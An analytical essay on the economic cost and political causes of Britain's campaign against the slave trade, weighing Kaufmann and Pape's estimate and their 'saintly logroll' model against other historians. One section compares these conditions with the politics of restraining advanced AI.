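Eltis and Engerman (2000) examined how slavery could have given British industry a head start by providing markets for British goods, profits to invest, and cheap raw materials or cheap food for workers. They also discussed Thomas Malthus's idea that people worked harder to afford luxuries such as sugar. To judge the size of the effect, they compared sugar with other industries by value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it bought from other businesses. They estimated the value added of West Indian sugar at about £5.4 million in 1805, or around 2 percent of British GDP. They concluded that slavery did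 not cause the Industrial Revolution. *Slavery and British Industrialisation*, a survey of the dispute, calls their article a lucid refutation of Williams's more dramatic claims.

Eltis and Engerman's 2 percent is half of the 4 percent that Kaufmann and Pape give for West Indian sugar at the same date. Eltis and Engerman subtract the plantations' purchases, but that can explain only a small part of the gap, because they treat about nine-tenths of the output as value added. The rest may arise because Kaufmann and Pape used the price of sugar in Britain, which included shipping and insurance, instead of the price in the islands.

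The lower figure makes the table's line for exports to the West Indies look high. The islands paid for British goods mainly with sugar. Their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter in the decades after 1807, and a quarter of 2 percent is 0.5 percent of national income. Yet the table puts lost exports alone at 0.54 percent. To get that number, one has to assume that the islands would have spent almost all the income they lost on British goods, or that their output would otherwise have grown along with the British economy. Drescher's evidence about unused land suggests that such growth was possible, but it is still an assumption about sixty years of trade.

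Malthus's idea would raise the estimate. If cheap sugar encouraged people to work more, then higher sugar prices reduced output as well as costing households money. The table leaves out this effect, and nobody seems to have estimated it for the years after 1807.

### Slavery wealth and British industry

Heblich and colleagues give the strongest evidence that slavery mattered more to Britain than its share of output suggests. Previous work mostly used figures for the whole economy, where it is hard to separate the effect of slavery from everything else that changed. Heblich and colleagues instead compared places within England and Wales, which they divided into 849 hexagons of 200 square kilometres each. They matched local data on jobs, property values and cotton mills to the government's compensation records, which show where slave owners lived in 1833 and how many people they held.

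Places with more slave owners had more industry, but this could simply mean that people in prosperous places had more money to invest in slaves. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the weather at sea:

1. Poor winds lengthened some slave ships' voyages. Ten extra days raised the death rate among the captives by 2.3 percentage points, or about eight more deaths on a ship carrying 350 people.
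2. Deaths reduced the traders' income, and traders with worse luck were more likely to leave the business. After five voyages, over a third of owners with below-average mortality continued, compared with less than a fifth of the others.
3. Traders who stayed often became plantation owners, or passed contacts and advice to people in the places their families came from. The researchers located these places with family trees.
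4. Areas linked to luckier traders had more slave owners in 1833, for reasons that had little to do with how prosperous the areas had been before.

Increasing this additional slave wealth by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, raised manufacturing's share of employment by 0.90 standard deviations and property values by 0.84, and lowered agriculture's share by 0.75. Property values from 1086 and 1334, before Britain entered the slave trade, did not differ significantly between areas linked to lucky and unlucky traders. The effects were much smaller in areas where slave traders' ancestors had lived but nobody owned slaves in 1833, which suggests that the wealth itself mattered rather than a local taste for risk.

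Local comparisons cannot show the effect on the whole country, since industry in one area may have drawn workers from another. The researchers therefore built an economic model in which owners invest either in local manufacturing or in slave plantations. Access to plantations raises the return on saving, so owners build up more capital, and some of it goes into factories at home. They used the model to compare Britain in 1833 with a Britain that had never taken part in slavery, and found that slavery had raised national income by 3.5 percent. Incomes grew so slowly at the time that this equalled about a decade of growth in income per person. Capital owners' income rose by 11 percent and workers' welfare by 3 percent, while landowners lost slightly under 1 percent.

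The 3.5 percent can't replace the 1.8 percent, because it measures what Britain had gained from slavery by 1833, not what it lost from abolition afterwards. Ending slavery did not destroy the cotton mills that slave owners had already paid for. Owners also received £20 million, some of which they could invest in Britain. The finding is still a reason to think the table leaves something out, since no line covers the factories that later plantation profits would have financed.

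If the whole 3.5 percent had disappeared gradually between 1833 and 1867, the average loss over Kaufmann and Pape's sixty years would have been roughly 1 percent of national income a year. This estimate is generous because it assumes that investors found nothing to replace the plantations. Part of the loss would also duplicate the table's lines for lost business. The model itself takes world prices as fixed, which may be unrealistic for an empire that had recently produced more than half of the world's sugar.

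In *Horses, Serfs, Slaves, and Transitions*, Lambert (2024) also finds that slavery provided a substantial part of British investment before the Industrial Revolution. He cautions that his models mostly show correlation, so they add little to the estimate of what abolition cost.

Wright (2020) argues that the United States did not need slavery to grow cheap cotton. Free farmers could grow it efficiently on farms of any size, and the price of cotton returned to its prewar level after two decades of war, abolition and Reconstruction. This weakens Eltis's case that Britain gave up cheaper cotton goods by opposing slavery. The argument does not extend to sugar in the West Indies, because sugar needed large investments in fixed equipment.

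### Gains to set against the loss

The loss would also be smaller if the campaign had brought Britain some wealth or power in return. Kaufmann and Pape looked for such gains and found almost none. Some supporters had hoped that Africans would buy more British goods once the slave trade ended, but trade statistics show no such growth. The navy acquired bases in West Africa, but they were thousands of miles from the sea routes that mattered to British commerce. The first with much commercial promise was Lagos, acquired in 1861. The bases became somewhat more useful when European powers divided up Africa in the 1880s, but nobody could have foreseen that in 1807.

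Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence that British ministers cared about weakening Cuba and Brazil, which competed with Britain's own sugar colonies. By the late 1830s, cutting off those countries' supply of captives would mainly have made tropical goods more expensive for British consumers. The West Indian planters would have gained, but by then they had no political influence.

Even if m is low, Parliament may have thought it was giving up a lot, because it had to decide before anyone knew how easily merchants would find other work. Opponents of abolition publicised the likely costs, and estimates by people with no stake tended to be pessimistic, but abolitionist leaders usually played the costs down. Britain may therefore have been willing to accept a larger loss than it suffered, which would make the case better evidence of the losses a state will risk than of those it can bear.

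### A range for the loss

A reasonable range for the costs in the table is about 0.4 to 1 percent of national income a year. This leaves out the indemnity and the lost customs revenue and takes m to be between 0.1 and 0.5. The lower value of m comes from Eltis's figures on profits, although they apply directly only to the slave trade. The upper value already assumes that people and capital did badly for sixty years in a quickly industrialising economy, and Kaufmann and Pape give no evidence for anything higher.

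The range has no firm upper limit because it excludes the factories that further plantation profits might have financed. Adding the full 1 percent from the rough calculation would bring the total to between 1.4 and 1.9 percent, close to the printed figure. Nobody has measured how much of that growth Britain lost, so 1.8 percent remains possible, but the table alone does not establish it.

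## How a religious minority moved Parliament

Most of the politicians who voted for abolition did not belong to the movement that demanded it. Before 1806 William Wilberforce, who led the cause in the House of Commons, could count on about thirty firm supporters there, whom opponents mockingly called the Saints. Outside Parliament, the movement's core was the Protestant Dissenters, who did not worship in the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5 percent of the adult population in 1807. To explain how such a small minority got the state to accept such a large loss, Kaufmann and Pape describe a kind of bargain they call a saintly logroll.

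### How a saintly logroll works

In an ordinary logroll, legislators trade votes. Those from a farming district might support a new harbour in return for coastal legislators' support for a grain subsidy. The Saints could not offer such a trade. They disagreed with one another about most issues other than slavery, so no party could rely on their votes on those issues, and their religion forbade them to compromise on slavery. A party that helped them had to accept the costs of their programme and look for some reward other than votes in Parliament.

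In Kaufmann and Pape's model the reward is usually legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance that the people in power have a right to govern. Such a bargain is most likely when these conditions hold:

1. A minority is so committed to a moral cause that it will bear high costs for it and will not settle for something else.
2. The ruling faction fears for its hold on power.
3. The wider public approves of the cause, so whoever grants it looks more deserving of office.
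4. The demand threatens the rulers' own position less than the other reforms people are asking for.
5. More than one faction could work with the minority, which can then turn to a rival if the first refuses.

They illustrate the last condition with the American anti-abortion movement, which they thought came closest to the abolitionists in numbers and commitment. But the movement was too close to one end of the political spectrum to have the same leverage. A saintly logroll would form only if Democrats preferred working with the movement to working with moderate Republicans.

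### The vote of 1807

Abolitionists showed their strength through petitions. In 1788 they sent Parliament 102, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of all adult men. People at the time noted that this was more than the number who had elected that Parliament. The Tories, the conservative and aristocratic faction that governed for most of the period, could have ignored the petitioners for some time. But William Pitt, then prime minister, warned in 1795 that blocking every reform would risk building up revolutionary anger.

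Abolition was only one of the reforms in dispute. The main parliamentary groups took these positions, in a shortened version of Kaufmann and Pape's chart:

| Reform | Hard-line Tories | Pragmatic Tories | Whigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the king's power over governments | No | No | Yes |
| Reform of Parliament | No | Minor | Moderate |
| Equal rights for Catholics and Dissenters | No | Yes | Yes |
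| Abolition of the slave trade | No | Varied | Yes |
| Relief for the working class | No | No | No |

Religious equality was harder to pass than abolition, although the pragmatic Tories' support for it in the chart would suggest the opposite. The king opposed Catholic emancipation, and the issue helped to bring down Pitt in 1801. By 1807 abolition faced no such opposition at court, and its effects would fall mainly overseas. Conservatives also expected parliamentary reform to lead to further demands, while a ban on the slave trade would leave the political order at home unchanged.

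Even this relatively cheap concession took nearly twenty years. The Commons passed abolition bills in 1792 and 1793, but the Lords shelved them. War with revolutionary France then turned conservatives against all reform. Abolition looked revolutionary because the French had abolished slavery and nearly every British republican wanted to abolish the slave trade. It became respectable again after Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, because the British could present abolition as proof of their moral superiority over France. The naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 also made the empire safer.

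Pitt died in January 1806. Lord Grenville's coalition, which followed, was the first government determined to pass abolition. Charles James Fox's Whigs dominated it, though it also included the hard-line Tory Lord Sidmouth. Parliament banned the trade to captured French colonies in May, and the Whigs gained seats in the November election. In February 1807 the Commons voted for a complete ban by 283 to 16, according to CEME's *William Wilberforce* (2024). The government fell over Catholic emancipation within weeks, which suggests that Kaufmann and Pape are right that abolition was the politically easier reform.

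Their account of the ruling faction is less convincing. They write that the Tory elite saw abolition as a way to repair its legitimacy, but the ministry that carried the bill was mainly Whig, and the Whigs already supported abolition. Tory consent still mattered because Tories had an overwhelming majority in the Lords. But the immediate cause was a change of government, brought about by Pitt's death. The need for legitimacy better explains why many conservatives gave way than why the government acted.

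Supporters also appealed to the national interest. *The abolition of the slave trade* (Coffey 2006) credits the evangelical lawyer James Stephen with persuading Parliament that ending the trade would weaken the colonies of Britain's rivals. Kaufmann and Pape call this argument a thin pretence. When a critic in the Lords accused Grenville of using it as a disguise, Grenville replied that if this were true, "I should be glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition." The strategic argument fits the act of 1806 fairly well, since Britain would probably have to return the captured colonies after the war, but it does not explain why Parliament ended the trade to Britain's own colonies in 1807.

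### Emancipation in 1833

Abolitionists had expected planters to treat their slaves better once they could no longer replace them. When this did not happen, they began a second campaign in 1823, to free the slaves themselves. Its parliamentary leader, Thomas Fowell Buxton, made little progress for seven years. *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor, 2020) describes how the foreign secretary, George Canning, answered Buxton's first motion with resolutions that promised improvement and achieved nothing. In 1824 the government issued new rules, drafted by the planters, for the treatment of slaves in Trinidad.

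The Tories split over Catholic emancipation in 1829, and the Whigs came to power in late 1830. An economic depression, poor harvests and rural riots increased the demand for parliamentary reform. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men and redistributed seats to the towns. After it, the three largest groups of Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, though they were about 6 percent of adults.

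Dissenters were unusually united in how they voted. Where historians can identify their votes in 1830 and 1832, they preferred Whigs to Tories by margins from 70–30 to 97–3. The Wesleyan Methodists, who alone made up slightly more than 8 percent of voters, tended to be conservative on other matters but voted mainly on slavery in these elections. Abolitionists asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation and published a national list that separated the "pledged" from the "irredeemable". Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats in 1832.

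Campaigners still had to push the new Parliament to act. The Whig leader in the Commons set a date for a bill only after Buxton threatened, in April 1833, to introduce his own motion. In May campaigners submitted 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of eligible voters, and more than 300 delegates marched to Downing Street. Parliament then passed emancipation, but on terms that suited property owners. Most abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person, but the upper-class members who still dominated both parties refused to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

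This was closer to ordinary electoral pressure than the bargain of 1807 was. By Taylor's account, the Commons that met in 1833 was the first with a majority for abolishing slavery, so the Saints no longer depended on a ruling faction for votes. Dissenters already favoured the Whigs by wide margins, so they could not easily threaten to join the Tories. Kaufmann and Pape could reply that many members gave their pledges to win Dissenting votes and had no deep conviction. That would still be a bargain with a minority, but one made more for votes than for legitimacy.

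Enslaved people also put pressure on the government to end slavery. About 60,000 rose in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and Taylor argues that the rebellion made ministers fear losing the Caribbean to civil war unless they ended slavery. Kaufmann and Pape mention the revolt mainly because the British public was disgusted when planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. If Taylor is right, ministers had a practical reason for emancipation as well as a moral one, and Britain accepted some of the West Indian losses after 1833 to avoid a war rather than as a moral sacrifice.

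### Why supporters accepted the cost

Many people in Britain disapproved of slavery long before anyone organised against it. In 1772 a court ruled that a slave who reached Britain could not be forced back to the colonies. Attempts to defend slavery on principle then died out, but for another decade almost nobody demanded action. Something more than disapproval was needed to make people willing to accept sacrifices to end slavery.

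Many abolitionists acted out of fear. They believed that God rewards and punishes whole nations and that all of England was answerable for the sin of the slave trade. In the pamphlet that began mass agitation in 1783, Quakers asked whether so great an evil could go unpunished. Some thought the punishment had already started, since Britain lost its American colonies that year. The clergyman Peter Peckard, whom Coffey quotes, reminded readers that ancient Tyre had grown rich by trading in people and that God had levelled it. In 1807 James Stephen told readers that Britain faced war and possible revolution because God was angry, and that the source of his anger lay in Africa and the West Indies.

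Wilberforce made the same appeal in his 1807 *Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade*, quoted in the Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*. He called the trade a "national crime" and urged everyone who was not perfectly sure that Providence was a fable to help relieve the state of its guilt. By this argument, a reader who thought divine punishment merely possible had a reason to support abolition as a precaution.

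Dissenters also had grievances of their own. The law barred them from the universities and military commissions, and required them to marry in Anglican chapels. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries, and the local Anglican clergy, whose incomes the planters supported, condoned it. The Church of England itself owned two slave plantations on Barbados. Many Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as a single corrupt system, and attacking slavery was one way to attack it.

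Kaufmann and Pape think this sense of corruption at home was essential. A moral campaign weakens a state relative to its rivals, but people who believe their country is corrupt can put its reform ahead of its wealth. Those who believe it is just will want to preserve its strength, both to defend what it has achieved and to do good later, which is why some conservatives opposed abolition even though they thought slavery immoral.

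Fear of punishment complicates the idea that Britain made its sacrifice for strangers. Kaufmann and Pape count material losses as an outside observer would, and by that standard abolition was costly. But many supporters expected war, revolution or the ruin of the empire if Britain did not abolish the trade, so they believed abolition protected England as well as Africans. It is impossible to know how many of them would have accepted the same losses for Africans alone.

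### Universal principles and foreign networks

Other scholars give more weight to concern for humanity in general. When Kaufmann and Pape wrote, several international relations theorists argued that activist networks spread moral ideas between countries, and that ideas of universal human equality spread especially well. Kaufmann and Pape thought the British case contradicted both claims.

Their evidence on networks is strong. American Quakers circulated some early literature in England, including a book by the teacher Anthony Benezet that influenced the Methodist leader John Wesley, but British organisers soon relied on their own resources. Friendship with French abolitionists harmed the British movement. A 1792 pamphlet accused Wilberforce and his colleague Thomas Clarkson of being Jacobins, the most radical of the French revolutionaries, and the movement took more than ten years to recover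 from the association. British support later embarrassed abolitionists in France in a similar way.

The claim about universal principles is more doubtful. Kaufmann and Pape point out that abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile workers. But Coffey finds appeals to universal brotherhood throughout the same writings that warn of God's anger. Granville Sharp, an early campaigner, wrote that the gospel "makes us citizens of the world" and also wrote *The Law of Retribution*, a book about God's vengeance on slaveholding nations. The movement's emblem showed a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Up to 400,000 Britons stopped buying sugar and rum from the slave colonies. Since the same people used both arguments, we can't tell from their writings which one moved them more.

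In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez gives universal principle the most weight. She calls the suppression of the slave trade perhaps the greatest success in the history of human rights law and treats international treaties as central to it. She could be right about the later enforcement abroad even if Kaufmann and Pape are right about Britain's decisions, because a government can enter a campaign for domestic political reasons and then use treaties to carry it out.

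Comparing groups is a better test of motives than reading pamphlets. In *Beyond and against capitalism*, Stamatov (2014) uses such comparisons to challenge the theory that commerce taught people to care about distant strangers. British slave traders were among the most sophisticated merchants of their time, yet none joined the abolitionists. Industrialists in France and Catalonia sided with slavery. Many of the richest British Quakers accepted abolition only under pressure from a reforming minority that had gained control of their church's governing bodies. Stamatov agrees with Kaufmann and Pape that a committed minority was important, and his findings suggest that it had to win over its own church before it could win over Parliament.

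Walvin, in *'Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries'*, says a general consensus has formed this century that Britain gave up the slave trade and slavery for economic reasons, though he thinks it overlooks deep cultural changes. In 1999, Kaufmann and Pape had described the idea that abolition served British capitalism as discredited. Some evidence also suggests that politicians acted on principle more than the logroll model implies. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of Gwee and Tan, ideology was the main influence on later votes on whether to keep the naval patrols.

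### Brown on timing and chance

In *Moral Capital*, Christopher Brown asks why the movement began in the late 1780s, although people had known about the slave trade for generations and many already thought it wrong. He says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people seldom act on their ideals and more often find ways to justify what makes them uncomfortable. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks people do despite knowing it is cruel.

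In Brown's view, the American Revolution created the conditions for change. Until then, nobody with power in the British Empire had much reason to raise the subject of slavery, because everyone except the enslaved benefited from it. During the dispute over American independence, colonists blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about slavery at first, but both had now admitted that it deserved blame. The revolution also removed the North American slaveholders from the empire. Brown thinks they would have resisted any attempt by London to interfere with slavery if they had stayed.

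Kaufmann and Pape also connect the movement's timing with the loss of America, but they think the loss mattered because people saw it as God's punishment. Their explanation is compatible with Brown's, though he differs from them more on motives. He argues that nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered at least as much as ending slavery. Quakers wanted to preserve their distinctive way of life, and Clarkson wanted to make his name. Brown does not consider them insincere for this, and he doubts that anyone acts from a single motive.

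He also gives chance a larger role. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. If Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. The logroll model depends on chance too, since it requires a determined minority and a receptive government at the same time. It can explain why abolition passed when the two coincided, but it doesn't predict how often they will.

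Kaufmann and Pape accept that they cannot test their theory on the case from which they built it. They also chose that single case for its extreme cost, so it contains no failures. A test of whether their conditions produce costly moral action would have to include moral minorities that met the same conditions but failed to bring about such action.

*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) accepts Kaufmann and Pape's point that close elections gave abolitionists unusual influence, but objects to using the campaign as a model today. It argues that politics, society and warfare have changed too much, and that the campaign's admirers tend to ignore what happened in the countries Britain pressed. Brazil's 1831 ban on the slave trade had no effect, and the article attributes the success of the country's later law partly to a stronger Brazilian state. The article treats the whole cost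 of about 2 percent a year as the cost of the campaign against the trade to Brazil, although Kaufmann and Pape's estimate covers far more than that.

### The strength of the losers

The West India interest had a lot to lose, since West Indian sugar was worth 2 to 4 percent of national income. Yet it had few firm supporters in the Commons. Estimates put them at about 20 to 36 between 1796 and 1807, 35 to 56 in the mid-1820s, and 12 to 19 in 1833. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the interest "was never strong politically".

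The House had 658 members from 1801, so the interest's 20 to 36 members made up about 3 to 5.5 percent of it. That was roughly in line with sugar's share of the economy and close to the share held by the Saints, whose thirty members made up about 4.6 percent. Neither side could win without support from the hundreds of uncommitted members, so the interest's strength depended on how many of them voted with it.

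For a long time the planters' interest could win many allies beyond its firm supporters, so counting only the latter understates its influence. Conservatives sympathised with the planters as fellow landowners, wanted to protect private property and regarded the colonies as vital to the empire. Taylor shows that in the 1820s the planters' allies included Canning, the home secretary Robert Peel and the president of the Board of Trade. The government's chief whip, whose job was to know every member's weaknesses, was also the agent for the slave colony of Demerara. Coleman (2021), in *An exercise in self-flagellation*, finds Taylor's book more polemical than historical and complains that it barely analyses the interest, but the offices these men held are easy to verify.

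The interest had admirers outside Parliament too. Petley's *British links and the West Indian proslavery argument* quotes a letter that Admiral Nelson wrote from his flagship to a Jamaican planter, condemning "the damnable and cursed doctrine of Wilberforce and his hypocritical allies". But the planters could see opinion turning. As early as 1793 one of them, Bryan Edwards, wrote that "the age itself is hourly improving in humanity", a line Petley also quotes. In 1806 even Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced a member of Parliament famous for defending the trade with a supporter of abolition.

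The planters' lobby collapsed when its allies had more to lose by helping it than by deserting it. In 1807 the court and the bishops abandoned it. The Reform Act later abolished many rotten boroughs, tiny constituencies that a patron could control, and dozens of the planters' allies lost their seats. The planters could still get £20 million for their slaves because even members who no longer defended slavery wanted to protect property.

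### Which conditions hold for AI

The British figures give reason not to judge the AI industry's political strength by its size alone. AI investment as a share of American output, like sugar as a share of British income, does not measure how many legislators will defend the industry when doing so becomes unpopular. AI companies are also spending money on the 2026 American elections. This gives them a kind of influence that the planters did not get from their seats in Parliament, because campaign money can go to either party and is not lost when electoral boundaries change.

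The most important difference is where the losses would fall. British conservatives could give up the slave trade without disturbing the political or economic order at home. A halt to advanced AI would hurt companies, investors and workers inside the country that imposed it, who could vote or lobby against its government. It therefore looks hard for a broad halt to meet the condition that the demand require less sacrifice than other reforms.

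A narrow demand is easier to meet. Abolitionists first attacked only the slave trade and left existing plantations alone, although they expected slavery to decline once the trade ended. A ban limited to superintelligence would likewise leave current AI products in use. The ban would still be expensive if investors had funded those products because they expected much more powerful ones to follow.

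Public approval is probably the easiest condition to satisfy, and polls on banning or slowing superintelligence are a reasonable way to check it. They are a poor measure of the first condition, a minority willing to make sacrifices for what it wants. A majority that tells pollsters it favours a ban may resemble the British public in the 1770s, when most people thought slavery wrong and did nothing about it. The Wesleyan Methodists mattered in 1832 because they would vote against candidates they otherwise preferred. To measure similar commitment on AI, pollsters would have to ask people whether the issue would change their vote and what they would give up.

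The condition about rival parties is more promising. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so its supporters are not confined to one end of American politics, whereas the anti-abortion movement's were. Close elections also give parties a reason to court small groups of voters. But a party gains from courting a group only if the group will reward it and the party would rather concede to that group than to the industry's defenders. States without competitive elections would need another route to restraint.

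Like the abolitionists, advocates of AI restraint often believe that their own country is in danger. But the abolitionists thought Britain could escape most of the danger by acting alone. They saw the guilt as national, so leaving the slave trade would remove Britain's reason to fear God's punishment even if France and Spain carried on. This made unilateral sacrifice reasonable to a believer in 1807. A country that stops building dangerous AI is still exposed to the systems that others build, so fear for the nation can be a reason to keep up with rivals as well as a reason for restraint.

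## Why Britain kept paying, and what it would not give up

Britain gave up 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years through a series of smaller decisions in Parliament. No government asked Parliament to approve the total, and supporters of each decision usually underestimated what would have to follow. In 1807 abolitionists thought other countries would soon copy the British ban. They also expected planters to treat enslaved people better, which would have protected the islands' labour supply.

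Both expectations made the ban look cheaper than it was. If Cuba and Brazil had also stopped importing captives, the British islands would probably have kept much more of the sugar market. In Kaufmann and Pape's table, lost exports to the West Indies and lost sugar freight total 0.77 percent of national income a year, and much of that loss depended on foreign planters continuing to import captives. Losing the slave trade itself would have cost Britain 0.55 percent whatever other countries did.

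### How the campaign grew

At first, action against foreign slavers cost Britain almost nothing extra. Until 1814 it was at war with nearly all the slave-trading nations and would have attacked their ships anyway. When peace came, abolitionists collected a record 750,000 signatures, and the government pressed for a general ban at the Vienna negotiations. It won few useful concessions. Between 1808 and 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the trade, but none accepted terms that would have kept slavers from using its flag.

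Britain wanted the right to search foreign ships, joint courts to try the ones it seized, and the power to condemn a ship that was fitted out for slaving but had no captives aboard. The last of these mattered a great deal because, until the late 1830s, the courts could condemn a slave ship only if the navy had caught it with enslaved people on board (Wills, 2012, *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*). A slaver waiting empty off the coast was therefore safe from condemnation, however obvious its purpose.

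By the mid-1830s Britain had freed its own slaves, but two decades of diplomacy had achieved little. It nevertheless sent more ships, pressed harder for treaties and paid for schemes that the abolition societies proposed. It could instead have reversed its policy, as France had under Napoleon, or enforced only its own import ban, as the United States did.

Some of these schemes failed badly. In 1840 abolitionists persuaded the government to appoint one of their own, David Turnbull, as consul-general in Havana. He was to press the Cuban authorities to register slaves, so that officials could identify and free people traders had landed illegally. A slave revolt in 1844 led to harsh repression of free black people, and in 1845 a new law forbade anyone to search plantations for illegally imported slaves. Abolitionists in Cuba were worse off than before, but Britain did not abandon the campaign.

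### What Britons knew, and when

Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britons understood how expensive their policy was. If they hadn't, the policy would have been a mistake rather than a sacrifice. But much of the evidence shows what people had learned by the 1840s, so it doesn't show whether they had accepted the expense at the start.

In two cases, people clearly accepted a cost in advance. The Sheffield cutlers who petitioned in 1789 expected to lose exports to Africa, and Parliament knew the price of the 1833 indemnity when it approved the payment. In the table, exports to West Africa and the indemnity come to 0.26 percent of national income, about a seventh of the printed total. Liverpool's election of an abolitionist member of Parliament in 1806 suggests that some voters also accepted the loss of the slave trade, though people choose a member for many reasons. Opponents had warned about the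 other costs too, so Parliament must have known something about them.

Britons learned only after the 1807 vote that foreign governments would not cooperate, and that enslaved people fared no better after 1807 or under apprenticeship. The sugar debates of the early 1840s then showed the public that free workers could not produce sugar as cheaply as slaves did. By then, anyone who followed politics knew that the policy was expensive and not working well. The decisions to continue after 1840 are therefore better evidence than the 1807 vote that Britain knowingly made a sacrifice.

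Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters' electoral power was the main reason governments persisted, but they also point to habit. Officials who worked on suppression every day did not need a new decision from Parliament to carry on. The Foreign Office had a Slave Trade Department from 1821. James Stephen, a son of the abolitionist lawyer James Stephen, held senior posts in the Colonial Office until 1847. Lord Palmerston, who was foreign secretary or prime minister for much of the period, generally supported the cause.

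Kaufmann and Pape suggest that other countries' refusal to help may even have strengthened British resolve. When several states share a moral project, each can ask whether it is paying more than its share. Britain was paying nearly everything, so its politicians could present the campaign as a matter of national pride and an example to the world. This runs against the usual view that states take on a burden more readily when others share it.

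### The size of the patrols

The navy sent a handful of cruisers to West Africa in 1808, according to Sullivan. Wills counts six ships in 1818, fewer than ten throughout the 1820s, and 27 by 1848. Kaufmann and Pape give averages of fewer than ten ships before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. These counts agree well, and the force roughly tripled in about ten years, but even at its largest it had to watch some 2,000 miles of coast.

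Estimates of the squadron's share of the navy are harder to compare. Gwee and Tan used new archival data to follow the patrols over time in *The Long Campaign*, which Tan lists as a 2025 article in *Explorations in Economic History*. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they found that the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the fleet at their peak in the late 1840s and early 1850s. Biggar puts the share at over 13 percent, but he counts men, not ships.

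The 14 percent figure is consistent with the ship counts if "the fleet" means ships in active service. A squadron of 27 to 36 ships would be 14 percent of a fleet of about 190 to 260. It would be a much smaller share of all the ships Britain owned, because the navy kept many out of use in peacetime.

Biggar's figure of 13 percent of the navy's men is harder to explain. Wills says the navy nearly always sent its smallest warships to West Africa, with crews of 60 to 135, so the squadron's share of the men should have been well below its share of the ships. At those crew sizes, 27 ships carried at most about 3,600 men. That would be 13 percent only if the whole navy had about 28,000 men, fewer than it had in the 1840s. Biggar's source may have used a year when the squadron was larger, or included crews on other stations. Neither percentage measures the squadron's share of naval spending, which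 was probably lower because small ships were cheaper to run.

The total cost of the suppression effort is also disputed. Sullivan puts it at almost £40 million and Eltis at about £12 million, perhaps because they counted different things, such as payments to foreign governments. Spread over sixty years, £40 million is £667,000 a year, or 0.17 percent of an average national income of £400 million. If Sullivan is right, suppression cost more than three times the figure in Kaufmann and Pape's table, and the table's total rises from 1.78 to 1.90 percent. Even then, suppression makes up less than a tenth of that total.

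### What the patrols achieved

The navy freed a small fraction of the people traders shipped. According to Wills, it released nearly 200,000 of the estimated 3.2 million people who left West Africa as slaves between 1808 and 1863, or 6.2 percent. Sullivan and others use a figure of 150,000, which would be 4.7 percent. These percentages understate the patrols' effect because they don't count any voyages that traders cancelled for fear of capture, but they leave little doubt that most slave ships got through.

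These figures fit Gwee and Tan's finding that the patrols had only a modest effect. Marginal Revolution reports that by the middle of the century almost 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so closing Brazil's market could do far more than the patrols. The navy still kept ships off West Africa during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, including modern steamships it could have used elsewhere.

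By 1850 the policy had many critics. In a talk for History Reclaimed, a group that disputes hostile accounts of Britain's past, the naval historian Andrew Lambert says the anti-slavery patrol split the Liberals down the middle. Senior admirals complained in 1849–50 that the squadron took resources from more important duties. In 1850 the Commons debated a motion to withdraw it. The motion failed, partly because members argued that Britain had tied its reputation to the cause and would lose prestige by giving up. Parliament had come close to ending the patrols shortly before the campaign's greatest success, when British pressure led Brazil to close its market later that year.

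Gwee and Tan attribute support for the patrols in such votes mainly to ideology (principled opposition to the slave trade), while Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on electoral pressure. The two explanations are difficult to separate because Dissenting voters had helped elect members who shared their principles. Other economists can check Gwee and Tan's result using the replication files Tan links to, which is not possible for the 1.8 percent figure.

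These votes are good evidence that members were willing to pay for the patrols. But the patrols were cheap, and the same members had refused to accept a large and visible cost when they voted on sugar four years earlier.

### The sugar duties

By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, protecting colonial sugar cost British consumers about 25 times as much each year from 1835 to 1846 as the effort to suppress the slave trade. In 1841 Lord Melbourne's Whig government proposed ending the special duties on foreign grain, timber and sugar. Cheaper sugar would have been popular, but much of it would have come from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. Most abolitionist leaders opposed the change, and the debate came to focus almost entirely on its effect on the slave trade. When the Conservative leader, Robert Peel, sided with the abolitionists, 33 Whig members deserted the government and it fell.

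This is the clearest case of Parliament choosing an expensive policy after the cost was widely known. Still, the duties were older than the suppression campaign, and Parliament had not created them to fight slavery. Britain had long favoured colonial producers, and in 1840 it still gave preference to more than 80 of their products. The table below uses Absell's figures for raw sugar and helps to separate the aim of favouring colonial producers from that of fighting slavery. The rates are in shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds).

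| Period | Colonial sugar | Foreign sugar grown without slaves | Foreign slave-grown sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1840 to November 1844 | 25 | 66 | 66 |
| November 1844 to February 1845 | 25 | 36 | 66 |
| March 1845 to August 1846 | 14 | 23 | 63 |
| From August 1846 | 14 | 21 | 21 |

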